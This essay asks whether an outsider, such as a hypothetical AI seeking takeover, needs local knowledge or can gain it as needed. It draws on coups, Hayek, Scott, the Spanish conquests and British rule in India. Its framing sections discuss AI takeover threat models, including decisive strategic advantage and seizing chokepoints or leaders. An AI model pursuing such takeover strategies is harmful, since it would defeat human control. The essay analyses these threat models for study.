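# Does strategic advantage require local knowledge, or only the ability to acquire it on demand?

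## The question and the two answers to it

Anyone can look up a country's capital, ministries, central bank and largest firms. It is much harder for an outsider to find out who settles disputes in one of its rural districts, which families there owe money to which, or whether the police chief really answers to the governor. Residents know these things but seldom write them down. Facts like these, about the very many minor people, places and relationships that rarely or never appear in written records, can be called long-tail knowledge. The name comes from the shape of a graph that ranks subjects by how often people write about them, with a few very common subjects at one end and a long tail of rare ones at the other.

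Historians of empire have long asked how outsiders gain power over societies they barely understand. The same question now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because of how language models learn. A language model learns facts from an enormous body of text, and it tends to recall a fact more reliably the more often the text repeats it. Like a well-read foreigner, it may therefore describe a finance ministry's departments in detail but have no information about a village headman two hours' drive away.

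Some accounts of how AI could take over the world assume that this gap would not matter much. They describe a system with a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other areas large enough for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the size of the necessary lead depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than destruction, because a system that can black out a country can't necessarily run it, and the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

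People who think an outsider's lack of local knowledge is unimportant usually hold that power runs through a small number of well-documented centres, so whoever controls them needs to know little about anything else. The outsider can acquire any other knowledge on demand, by searching, observing or asking. Daniel Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors, who overthrew large empires on unfamiliar ground, belongs on this side. Critics reply that controlling people depends on knowledge of local actors that no document contains, and that the locals can withhold or falsify it when a stranger asks.

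### Power through a few places and offices

A chokepoint is a place, office or firm through which so much passes that whoever controls it can affect everyone who depends on it. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have studied economic chokepoints, the hubs of finance and supply that governments use against each other. Political chokepoints are easiest to see in a coup d'état.

In his handbook *Coup d'État* (2016, first published in 1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak explained how a handful of plotters can take over a whole state. They infiltrate a "small but critical segment of the state apparatus" (quoted in Quinlivan 1999) and use it to cut the government off from the rest. The plotters need everyone else only to do nothing, and Luttwak gave reasons to expect this in a poor and centralised state. Most people there take no part in national politics and see a new government as merely another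 lot of "them". Junior officials care about whoever can promote or demote them. The man at district headquarters, new or old, keeps his authority as long as he can pay salaries and has links to the capital. Senior officers and civil servants might resist, but they would be putting themselves in danger, and they are safe if they do nothing.

The chokepoint answer is strongest in the case of a coup. The plotters never learn who settles disputes in the district, but the district officer knows, or knows whom to ask, and he keeps doing his job under the new rulers. Delegation means having someone with local knowledge act for an outsider, who never needs to learn it, and a successful coup takes over delegation that is already in place across the whole country.

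Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) proposes a theory under which the centre may be smaller still, based on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others. An officer who hears that a coup has begun does not want to end up on the losing side or get his soldiers killed for it, so he backs whichever side he expects his fellow officers to back. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their own politics had little to do with the decision. On this theory, plotters should seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won, rather than argue that their cause is just. Officers who believe the announcement will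 back them, and if enough do, the coup will succeed.

The mechanism can also let a weaker side win. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the coup plotters commanded far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters called off the attack on parliament at the last moment because by then they were almost certain that their soldiers would disobey. If Singh is right, an attacker has to change what a fairly small number of officers expect to happen, and someone with a good command of the media might do that without entering a barracks.

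Several coups fit the theory badly. Turkish rebels in 2016 seized a major television station and broadcast their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 kept assuring colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but Orbach notes that this no longer sounded credible once it was known that Hitler had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whose word they held to be divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of the book for The Strategy Bridge, Beth Rabinowitz adds a case from Singh's own material, a 1967 attempt in Ghana that created plenty of confusion but collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. She suspects that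 a message of victory may work only where the regime has already lost its legitimacy. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so it is hard to say how widely the pattern applies.

Some of these failures are stronger evidence than others for the importance of local knowledge. Any foreigner could have learned in a library in 1936 that Japanese officers revered the emperor, but nobody could have looked up which mid-ranking officers in Ghana would stay loyal in 1967.

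Luttwak himself saw tight limits on what seizing the centre can achieve. He thought that plotters could carry out a coup in the United Kingdom but could not stay in power for long, because the public and the civil service understand the legal basis of government and would act to restore it. He wrote that power in such a country is like a "free-floating atmosphere", which nobody can seize. The centre may also lie outside the country. The Hungarian revolutionaries of 1956 quickly controlled the army, the police and the radio but still lost, because the old regime had depended on Soviet troops who took their orders from Moscow.

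Chokepoints also appear and disappear. In 1977 South Korea, under American pressure to coordinate better against commando raids from the North, merged the security services of its army, navy and air force into one command. Two years later the president was assassinated, and the general in charge of the merged command used it to take over the country. Luttwak thought this would have been impossible with three competing services. Rulers who fear coups keep their armed forces divided for this reason, with separate spies to watch each of them.

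A further difficulty with using the coup as a model for an ignorant outsider is that the plotters are insiders. Luttwak's handbook includes tables on the current posts of one military academy class, the recruitment prospects in a single battalion, and the part ethnic minorities play in Syrian politics. The plot fails without this long-tail knowledge, although the amount is modest because it concerns hundreds of people rather than millions.

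### Knowledge that stays with its holders

The classic statement of the opposing answer is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning, the idea that one authority could direct a whole economy. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might assemble the best scientific knowledge. But he thought that most of what keeps an economy going is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a certain machine stands idle, that a certain worker has a skill nobody is using, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Practically everybody has some knowledge like this that nobody else has.

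Hayek gave three reasons why such knowledge is hard to pass on. It goes out of date because circumstances change and people adjust to them every day. It cannot enter statistics because a statistician must combine things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be crucial to the decision. And others can benefit from it only if they leave the decision to the person who holds it or win his active cooperation. Hayek therefore concluded that a central authority must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

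If that is correct, better search does not remove the problem, because no record contains the fact at the time of the search. How much of this will stay true is debatable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to turn much local knowledge into data that a centre can use. Hayek's argument was also about efficiency, and by that standard a planner who wastes half the harvest has failed. A conqueror may be satisfied with seizing what is left.

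James C. Scott, a political scientist, extended the argument from efficiency to power. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) introduced the word legibility for how far a society has been recorded in forms that a distant authority can read and use. His essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names tell residents where each road goes, which is the most useful thing to know about it. But they are useless to an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls the road between Durham and Guilford Route 77.

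States once had very few standard names like Route 77. The premodern state was, in Scott's phrase, "partially blind": it knew little about its subjects' wealth, land, harvests, whereabouts or even names. Its officials either demanded too much, which caused flight or revolt, or demanded less than people could have given. Local elites worked to keep officials ignorant, because officials couldn't properly tax a harvest they knew little about. When Florence tried in 1427 to register the name, age and property of everyone in its territory, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. The state knew less about people the farther they lived from the city. The Cato Unbound essay attributes the registration's failure largely to foot-dragging by Tuscans who understood its purpose.

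Some knowledge would be out of reach even if everyone were willing to share it, because the people who use it have not put it into words, and often cannot. This is called tacit knowledge. Scott used a Greek word, mētis, for the practical know-how that comes only from experience, and illustrated its importance with the work-to-rule strike. Instead of walking out, workers follow the written rules to the letter, and production nearly stops because it depends on improvisations that no rulebook contains. An outsider who obtained every document in the factory would still not know how to make those improvisations.

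These arguments are strong, but they prove less than critics of the takeover scenarios sometimes want them to. Kings who knew almost nothing about most of their subjects still fought wars and collected taxes for centuries, though crudely and at great cost to those subjects. Much of Scott's history describes how states overcame illegibility through fixed surnames, standard measures, land surveys and censuses, and he is explicit that this made them far more capable. The process took a long time and met stiff resistance. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is over how much of that time a faster learner could save.

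### Ways of using local knowledge, and what it is for

An outsider who needs a local fact may already know it, ask for it, or delegate to someone who knows it. Each option has a different weakness. Facts the outsider already knows go out of date. Asking makes the outsider depend on an informant, a local person who supplies information and may have reasons to distort it. The Cato Unbound essay takes an example from the film *Witness*, in which a detective looks for an Amish boy with only a name to go on. The Amish have no telephones, so the directory is no help, and many of them share the same few surnames. He gets nowhere until the boy's mother cooperates. An outsider in this position needs a "local tracker", who can manipulate him because he has no independent way to check what the tracker tells him.

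In delegation, a local intermediary acts for the outsider as interpreter, broker, clerk, chief or ruler. This requires the least knowledge from the outsider, and it can work extremely well. Hayek's example is prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing why or being ordered to. An outsider with money can likewise buy a thousand sacks of grain without learning which farmers grew it. The outsider can check that purchase by counting the sacks, but one who pays for a district's loyalty may discover only in a crisis whether the intermediary delivered it. By then the intermediary may have used the outsider's money and soldiers against his own enemies.

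The amount of knowledge needed also depends heavily on the aim. An outsider needs less of it to deny somebody something than to seize an office. Luttwak counts six countries from which a state can buy advanced jet fighters, and observes that the buyer then needs a steady flow of spare parts. A supplier that cuts off the parts will in time ground the air force, even if it doesn't know who the pilots are. To seize an office, somebody must know which officers will join, which will wait and which will fight.

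To collect taxes, a state needs at least one fact about every household, although a crude one may do. For over a century, until 1917, France taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside without relying on the owner's word. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings. The treasury could make up the lost revenue by raising the rate, but living in dark, airless rooms harmed people's health for generations.

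Governing daily life is the most demanding aim. To settle a quarrel over a field, a ruler has to know who has farmed it, by what custom and with whose consent, and these facts differ from field to field. Much of the dispute about AI takeover is about which of these aims a system would need to achieve. A system that could deny people electricity or money might still be unable to govern them. Whether it would have to govern them depends on how much it still needed their work, and it would need a great deal of that work if it relied on human miners, electricians and truck drivers.

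Outsiders have pursued all four aims, with very different amounts of knowledge, from the Spanish captains of the sixteenth century to the AI agents of 2026. To compare such different cases one has to ask the same things about each:

1. What did the outsider want?
2. What did it know at the start?
3. Who supplied the rest, and for what return?
4. How did its errors come to light?

The return matters because it shows whose interests the help served. An ally who wants a rival destroyed will guide an outsider well to the rival's city but badly to his own granaries. An outsider can also make a serious mistake that looks like success for a long time. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony began replacing mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cheap to cut. According to the Cato Unbound essay, the new forests gave steady yields for nearly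 a century, until they had used up the soil that the old forest had built.

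## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He had never seen it and did not speak its language. A little over two years later he and his allies took its capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 soldiers, captured the ruler of the even larger Inca empire.

Daniel Kokotajlo based an argument about AI on these events in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts. His third case was Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with few resources, only a modest lead in technology and cunning, quarrels in its own ranks and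 "very little data about the world when the conquest begins". The conquistadors learned along the way who held power and who resented it. He thought an AI system that learned as well as they did could be dangerous even if it started out knowing very little.

Kokotajlo supports this with a thought experiment in which Cortés gives his equipment to 500 local warriors, trains them to use it expertly and goes home. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He suggests that the Spaniards' extra advantage was experience, since they had invaded unfamiliar societies before and nobody in Mexico had faced an invasion from overseas. If he is right, skill at learning about unfamiliar societies can be more useful than already knowing a place.

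### How Cortés found out what he needed

Most of the evidence about what Cortés knew comes from Cortés. He had sailed against the wishes of the governor of Cuba and badly needed royal approval, which he sought in long reports to the king. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, notes that these letters are the only documents we can be sure an eyewitness wrote during the conquest, and that they are loaded with political agendas. No surviving indigenous account is older than the 1540s. Townsend also finds little evidence that the Mexicans ever seriously believed Cortés was a returning god, a famous story that would neatly explain his success.

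The Spaniards knew the coast. Veterans of a 1518 expedition pointed out rivers and headlands to Cortés as they sailed past. But the Spaniards knew almost nothing about politics inland. When chiefs in Tabasco said that their gold came from "Culua" and "Mexico", nobody understood the words. The soldier Bernal Díaz del Castillo, in an extract published as *Doña Marina, Cortés' Translator*, recalled that "we paid little attention to it". A few weeks later, Cortés learned that a powerful ruler called Moctezuma lived in the interior. Elliott (1986), in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V*, calls this the fact he most needed to know. It was easy to learn, because Moctezuma's subjects on the coast all knew who ruled them.

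The Spaniards needed an interpreter to learn anything more detailed. One they had brought with them ran away in Tabasco and, according to the chiefs there, advised them to attack the Spaniards day and night. Another captive spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Aztec empire, but had to use signs to explain himself to Cortés. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard whom Cortés had picked up in Yucatán, spoke Maya but no Nahuatl. By luck, one of the twenty women the Tabascan chiefs gave the Spaniards, Malintzin or doña Marina, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl. She translated Nahuatl into Maya for Aguilar, who then translated it into Spanish.

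Malintzin had little choice about helping. By Díaz's account, her mother had given her away as a child, and she had now been given away two or three times. But the work brought her standing, and Díaz, writing decades later, remembered her as having absolute command among the Indians of New Spain.

The people of Cempoala, near the coast, gave Cortés his first account of the region's political divisions. The *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, dated October 1520, reports their complaint that Moctezuma had recently subdued them by force and took their sons for sacrifice, and says they wanted protection. They also told Cortés about Tlaxcala, an independent state at constant war with Moctezuma, and assured him that he would find friends there. Other towns, still loyal to Moctezuma, begged him to avoid Tlaxcala and offered to guide him by a road they said was safer. The Cempoalans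 called this a trap. Cortés had no way to check, so he followed the advice of the Cempoalans because he thought better of them.

The Cempoalans were right that Tlaxcala hated Moctezuma but wrong that it would welcome the Spanish. Warriors at the border killed two of Cortés's horses, and a series of battles followed. During the fighting, about fifty Tlaxcalans brought food to his camp and studied the ways in and out. The Cempoalans told Cortés that the visitors were spies. He took one aside and threatened him until he confessed that a night attack was coming, then questioned five or six more separately and heard the same story. He cut off the hands of all fifty and sent them home. Separate questioning is a good way to catch people who haven't had a chance to agree on a lie, but it can't expose a false story that they all believe or have rehearsed.

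When Tlaxcala's leaders made peace with the Spaniards, they said Moctezuma's lands surrounded them so completely that they had no salt or cotton. According to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), they gave the Spaniards tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, food, a refuge, and knowledge of the terrain and of local warfare. In return they expected the usual settlement in central Mexico, where a dominant state took tribute but left other states' politics, religion and economy alone.

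Moctezuma's envoys were in the camp too. They told Cortés not to trust the Tlaxcalans, and the Tlaxcalans told him not to trust the envoys. He was delighted, thanked each side in private and let each think he preferred it. Rival informants gave him some protection, because each had a motive to expose the other's lies. He also sent his own men to look when he could. A party that went to investigate a smoking volcano came back with news of a good road to the capital that Moctezuma's guides had not mentioned.

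Cholula, a city allied with Moctezuma, shows how far this protection went. The Tlaxcalans warned of an ambush there, and Cortés saw some of the signs they had described, including a blocked road, stones piled on rooftops and a few pits. A local woman then told Malintzin that an attack was coming and offered to shelter her, and a Cholulan whom Cortés questioned confirmed it. Cortés locked up the city's leaders and attacked first, killing more than 3,000 people in two hours by his own count. Townsend accepts that Cholula had turned on him, but other historians suspect that he or the Tlaxcalans exaggerated or invented the plot. The attack benefited Tlaxcala, because Cholula had been its ally until Moctezuma won the city over with presents. If Cortés was wrong about the plot, he could not have learned it from anything that happened afterwards.

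### The emperor as a source of information

In November 1519 the Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan, the island capital, as Moctezuma's guests. About a week later, according to Cortés, he used the killing of some Spaniards near the coast as a pretext to move Moctezuma into the Spaniards' quarters under guard. If his account is true, Cortés could now get local knowledge by asking. When he asked where gold came from, Moctezuma sent officials to show the Spaniards the sources in several provinces. When he asked about harbours, Moctezuma did not know of any, but the next day his people produced a chart of the whole coast, painted on cloth. When the lord of Texcoco rebelled, Moctezuma warned Cortés against attacking so strong a city. Instead, Moctezuma arranged to have the lord kidnapped, using men in the lord's circle whom he paid.

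The arrangement did not extend beyond the empire. Two rulers outside it admitted the Spaniards but not Moctezuma's people, whom they regarded as enemies.

According to *The Conquest of the Mainland*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, many historians doubt that Cortés took Moctezuma captive as he described. Kirkus Reviews summarises the historian Matthew Restall's view that Moctezuma was a canny strategist who meant to use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule. On that view, Cortés may have described favours Moctezuma did for his guests as acts of obedience.

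Within months, Cortés lost whatever control he had. In May 1520, while he was on the coast defeating a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred unarmed nobles at a festival. Alvarado later claimed they had been preparing a revolt. Whether or not they had, the massacre caused one. The city chose a new ruler, Cuitláhuac. The Spaniards brought Moctezuma out to address the people, but this didn't help, because he had been useful only while his people still obeyed him. The Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June, losing half their number and thousands of allies.

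### Whose war it was

The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, whose leaders could have killed them but renewed the alliance. According to Kokotajlo's summary, the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521 had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* gives 6,000 allies for the first entry into the city and 200,000 for the final assault. All these figures are rough, but even 80,000 allies would mean about eighty local fighters for every Spaniard in the attack.

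Restall argues that indigenous people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztec empire for decades and now had a chance to destroy it. It also gained a lasting benefit from the alliance. Carballo describes how its people pressed for semi-autonomy as an "Indian Republic" through the rest of the century and fought beside the Spaniards from Central America to what is now the south-western United States.

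The army that took Tenochtitlan poses a serious problem for Kokotajlo's thought experiment, which compares Spaniards who lack local knowledge with locals who lack Spanish experience, because that army had both local knowledge and Spanish experience. The Spanish contribution was still large, since Tlaxcala had never beaten the empire alone. Townsend gives the most weight to technology, including ships and navigation as well as steel and horses, and Cortés had thirteen boats built to control the lake around the city. He may also have benefited from being a stranger, because five hundred Tlaxcalans with cannon would have given their old enemies good reason to unite against them.

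The claim that the allies used the Spaniards fits less well with what came after, when the Spaniards broke their treaties and made themselves masters of the whole region. Tlaxcala's leaders understood Mexican politics far better than Cortés ever did, but they misjudged what kind of empire they were helping, and the best evidence about that was in the Caribbean and Spain. Moctezuma had a similar gap in his knowledge. After reading a 1,400-page history, Kokotajlo reported in a follow-up post, *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, that Aztec intelligence on Cortés's movements had been extremely good from the start. But the Aztecs did not understand cavalry, cannon or fighting at night, and they learned about these by losing battles.

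### Pizarro at Cajamarca

Pizarro began with better information. He had spent years exploring south from Panama, had trained interpreters and, as Kokotajlo found, had interviewed Cortés. The Incas apparently knew nothing about the fall of Mexico. Smallpox had reached them before the Spaniards did and killed the emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, had gone to war over the throne.

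Atahualpa had just won the Inca civil war when he agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca in November 1532. He left his main army behind and came with several thousand lightly armed men. The Spaniards ambushed them and took him alive. This was decapitation, the capture or killing of a state's leaders to defeat or control it. It worked well for some months. Atahualpa's orders kept his armies away and brought in a huge ransom of gold. Pizarro needed to know little to do this, mainly where Atahualpa was and that his subjects would keep obeying him in captivity.

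The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in 1533 and marched on Cuzco, the capital, with the help of Incas who had opposed him. They crowned one of Atahualpa's brothers, Manco Inca, as a puppet. Manco gained a throne and saw Atahualpa's party defeated. His loyalty proved false in 1536, when he escaped, raised an army and besieged Cuzco. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city. His successors held a smaller Inca state at Vilcabamba until 1572.

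### Disease and the choice of cases

Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan between September and December 1520. It killed Cuitláhuac and left many of the sick unable to walk. Elliott, quoted in the University of Warwick notes, thinks epidemics explain much of why Spanish success was so sudden and complete.

Readers of Kokotajlo's post made the same objection. He replied that smallpox came after Cortés had won over Tlaxcala and taken Moctezuma hostage, that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Albuquerque succeeded without any plague. He also argued that the conquistadors would have been vastly outnumbered even if nine-tenths of the population had died. His critics replied that losing nine people in ten makes a society more than ten times weaker, because its chain of command collapses. After further reading, Kokotajlo judged that Cortés would have had a better than 10% chance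 of success without the disease, and possibly better than 50%. That seems reasonable for the war itself. Disease probably mattered more afterwards, when repeated epidemics left fewer and fewer people who could have thrown the Spaniards out.

Another worry is that choosing only famous winners can make small forces seem more likely to win than they are. Kokotajlo replies that three such victories, by men from one corner of Europe within a few decades, can't be a coincidence. He also says he predicted a third case from the first two before he had heard of Albuquerque, and that the conquistadors had few failures compared with their successes.

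But they also had failures, some involving the same men. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with some 300 men, of whom four survived. Francisco de Montejo, one of Cortés's original company, invaded Yucatán in 1527, and by 1535 the Maya had driven out all his men. Hernando de Soto, who had been at Cajamarca, set out in 1539 with about 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States, taking chiefs hostage as Pizarro had taken Atahualpa. He died on the way, and about half his men got out. None of these commanders found an emperor whose capture would give them control of a whole country. They had steel, horses and as much experience as anyone alive, so experience alone can't explain the victories in Mexico and Peru.

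### Peoples without a capital to seize

Elliott argued that the two empires fell relatively easily because they depended on a single ruler and had machinery for controlling distant regions. The Spaniards took over that machinery, including the tribute system. In James C. Scott's terms, they inherited subjects whom the Aztecs and Incas had already made legible.

Niccolò Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* around 1513, before Cortés sailed for Mexico. In chapter 4, he compared how hard the Ottoman empire and France would be to conquer and then hold. The sultan ruled through servants whom he could appoint and move at will, so an invader would find no discontented lords to let him in and would have to beat a united state. But once he had won and wiped out the ruling family, nobody else would have the standing to lead a revolt. The king of France ruled among hereditary lords with subjects of their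 own. Some lord would always help an invader get in, but afterwards the lords would make the country very hard to hold.

The Aztec empire was closer to Machiavelli's France. Its subject towns mostly kept their own rulers, and Cempoala behaved like the discontented lord who helps an invader in. The Spaniards held Mexico for three centuries, though Machiavelli thought such states were hard to keep. The epidemics helped them, as did their willingness to let many local lords go on governing. Peru was closer to his Ottoman case, except that a civil war supplied the disloyal insiders he thought such a state would lack. He was right about the danger from a surviving royal family, since Manco and his heirs kept the resistance going.

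Neither of Machiavelli's models covers people with no king at all, or with dozens of small ones. The Spaniards met several.

| People | What there was to seize | Main Spanish campaign began | Independence ended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec empire | Emperor and capital | 1519 | 1521 | 2 |
| Inca empire | Emperor and capital | 1532 | Cuzco 1533, Vilcabamba 1572 | 1 and 40 |
| Chichimeca, northern Mexico | Leaders of separate bands | 1550 | About 1590 | 40 |
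| Maya of Yucatán and Petén | Many small states | 1527 | 1697 | 170 |
| Mapuche, southern Chile | Leaders of separate kin groups | 1550 | 1883, to Chile | 333 |

The Mapuche had war leaders but no ruler who could surrender on everyone's behalf, a difficulty that British officials later met in south-eastern Nigeria. The Mapuche also learned from the invaders. Lautaro, who had served the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia as a groom and knew how his cavalry fought, led the force that killed him in 1553. The Spaniards executed another leader, Caupolicán, in 1558, but the war went on. In 1598 the Mapuche killed a second governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, and over the next few years they destroyed or emptied every Spanish town on the mainland south of the Biobío river. Óñez de Loyola had ended the Inca state in 1572 by capturing its last ruler, but southern Chile had no equivalent ruler for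 him to capture.

Distance, wealth and terrain may explain part of this pattern. Southern Chile was remote, forested and much poorer than Peru, so Spain had less reason to persist there, though it did, and from the early 1600s the crown paid for a standing army. The Chichimeca are a better test because their country lay across the roads between Mexico City and the silver mines of Zacatecas, some of the most valuable ground in the Americas. The Spaniards had strong reason to win quickly, but the war lasted forty years. They ended it largely by giving food, clothing and tools to one band after another, and they brought Tlaxcalan families north to settle among the Chichimeca. Dry country and the Chichimeca's mobility, rather than poverty or remoteness, helped prolong the fighting.

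Terrain and lack of wealth, however, seem to have protected the last Maya kingdom, that of the Itza, much more than its form of government did. The Itza had a king and an island capital, but they lived deep in the forests of Petén, where there was little to plunder. When the Spaniards finally cut a road to the Itza's lake and built a ship there, they took the capital in a single day.

There are too few cases to separate these causes cleanly, especially since dense farming tends to produce wealth, roads and emperors together. Centralisation explains the speed of the first victories well, but it explains the end of resistance less well, since the Inca state at Vilcabamba held out about as long as the Chichimeca did. A few hundred outsiders could get an empire's officials, tribute and maps by capturing its emperor, at least until his people stopped obeying him. Elsewhere they had to find out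 who led each group and then defeat or pay them, and a bargain with one group did not bind its neighbours.

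## British rule in India and southeastern Nigeria

Cortés needed interpreters and allies for two years of war, but the British in India and Nigeria needed them for generations, because very few officials had to rule many millions of people. In both countries, the local staff who told the government about its subjects also told the subjects what the government wanted, so they could mislead either side.

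### A plot in Bengal

In 1757 the East India Company was a London trading firm with forts and warehouses in Bengal, a rich province of the declining Mughal empire. It wanted secure trading rights and a ruler who would keep the French out. Its officers distrusted the nawab, Siraj-ud-Daulah, and knew he had enemies at court. They still had to find out which enemies would act against him and whom the army would accept in his place.

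Omichund, a merchant who had long done business with the Company, proposed to put an army officer, Yar Lutf Khan, on the throne with the help of the British and the Jagat Seths, the most powerful bankers in Bengal. According to Temple, in *Indian Antiquary Vol 47*, Luke Scrafton, a Company employee, heard the details on 17 April. Within a week, Omichund had visited the head of the banking family to sound him out and had agreed preliminary terms with Yar Lutf Khan. William Watts, the Company's chief representative near the capital, approved the visit. The plotters soon switched to a stronger candidate, Mir Jafar, the army's paymaster. According to the National Army Museum in London, the bankers had good reason to help because the head of the family, Mahtab Rai, feared that the nawab would seize their fortune.

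Omichund wanted a large share of the nawab's treasure in return. Robert Clive, an outsider who commanded the Company's troops, responded by cheating this informant with two treaties, a false one that promised Omichund his money and a real one that left him out. On 5 June an Armenian go-between named Petros took Watts, hidden in a covered litter, to Mir Jafar's palace, where, Temple writes, the parties signed the real treaty.

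Historians disagree about who started the conspiracy. In *The Battle of Plassey, 1757*, a letter to the Company written a month after the victory, Clive reported that some of the nawab's principal officers "made overtures to us". This account was convenient for him because it made the overthrow of a ruler look like a response to an invitation. The Daily Star's *The Road to Plassey* argues that the British engineered the plot and drew the courtiers into it. Temple's dates support neither version fully, since the first proposal came from a merchant whose business was tied to the Company's. Whoever began it, the Company learned from insiders which bankers and commanders were ready to change sides.

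It could not learn from them whether Mir Jafar would keep his word. His messages became vague as Clive's army approached, and on 21 June Clive held a council of war, voted with the majority to halt, and then changed his mind. At Plassey two days later he had about 3,000 men and eight cannon. He estimated the nawab's army at 50,000 men with more than forty cannon. Most of those men served under commanders who had joined the plot and took little part in the fighting, and 22 of Clive's men died.

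Like plotters in a coup, the Company had needed detailed knowledge of perhaps a few dozen people at one court. Its partners had misjudged the Company rather badly. It deposed Mir Jafar in 1760, and his successor, Mir Qasim, had Mahtab Rai killed in 1763 while at war with the Company.

### Runners, scribes and news-writers

In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and over the following decades its armies moved up the Ganges plain. The Company had mainly needed to know about prices and cargoes, but now it needed to know about harvests, feuds and enemy troops. Bayly (1997), in *Empire and Information*, argued that it got much of this information by hiring the people who had gathered it for Indian rulers.

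These rulers had employed harkaras, runners who carried messages and spied. News-writers sent them regular reports, and munshis, elite scribes, handled their Persian correspondence. Some Indians also served the British as political secretaries. Guido Abbattista points out in *From the History of the Empire to World History*, edited by Griffo and Tagliaferri (2019), that such recruits gave the British access to whole networks of relatives and acquaintances. A Company officer could therefore use information from people he had never heard of.

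The scribes and runners could also work for someone else. Roque (2016), in a review of Bayly's book, describes the networks as volatile, likely to escape a ruler's control and turn against him. This happened to the Mughals and later to the British.

The British could not get some kinds of knowledge by hiring people who had it. Indian rulers learned a good deal by marrying into local families and worshipping alongside their subjects, which Bayly called "affective knowledge". News also travelled through gossip in the bazaars and through the women who arranged marriages. The British mostly lived, married and prayed apart from Indians, and they had few settlers in the countryside who might have told them what people were saying. According to Bayly, they also never grasped the political hints that Indian scribes conveyed through the ornate style of a Persian letter.

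Bayly tested his argument by comparing regions. In the plains of northern India, where the Company had taken over the old networks, it expanded successfully. In Nepal, Burma and Punjab it could not get into local intelligence networks, and its wars and diplomacy went less well. The comparison is suggestive, but these places differed in other ways. Nepal had mountains, Burma had forests and fevers, and Punjab had a large modern army. The Company still annexed Punjab in 1849, so weak intelligence there delayed conquest but did not prevent it.

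Money is another rival explanation. The Company could borrow from Indian bankers and pay its soldiers regularly, which many of its enemies could not do. But its credit also depended on local knowledge, because somebody had to know which bankers to approach and what they feared.

### False alarms and a missed rebellion

The British were most likely to believe in hidden enemies where they knew least. Bayly used the term "information panic" for alarm that spread among officials and other British residents who had too little information to tell whether a threat was real. He placed these panics below the level of the district office, where the government's reports ended and villagers knew things that never reached officials. Stories spread there about criminal guilds, religious fanatics and people who poisoned wells.

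The best-known case is that of the thugs, robbers who supposedly strangled travellers as members of a secret religious brotherhood. In the 1830s the government set up a department to hunt them. It relied heavily on captured men who escaped execution by naming others and describing the brotherhood's customs. Robbers did murder travellers, but historians still disagree about whether they belonged to anything like a single sect. Informants whose lives depended on having more to tell had a strong incentive to describe a large conspiracy, and officials who already believed in one had little reason to doubt them.

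Bayly thought that British knowledge of India worsened from about 1830. The government grew more confident in Western education and what it called "useful knowledge", and gave less weight to Indian experts and informants. It opened schools, improved the post and encouraged printing. India was becoming more legible, in Scott's sense, but officials were losing touch with the people who might have told them what the new records left out. Abbattista calls this a paradox of colonial rule, because the older Indian networks kept working alongside the government's, largely beyond its control.

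In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut and marched on Delhi, and rebellion spread across much of northern India. According to the publisher's summary of Bayly, the British failed to foresee the uprising partly because they misread information. Earlier that year, village watchmen had passed flat loaves of bread from village to village over hundreds of miles. District officers reported this but couldn't discover what it meant, and historians still disagree about whether it was connected to the rebellion.

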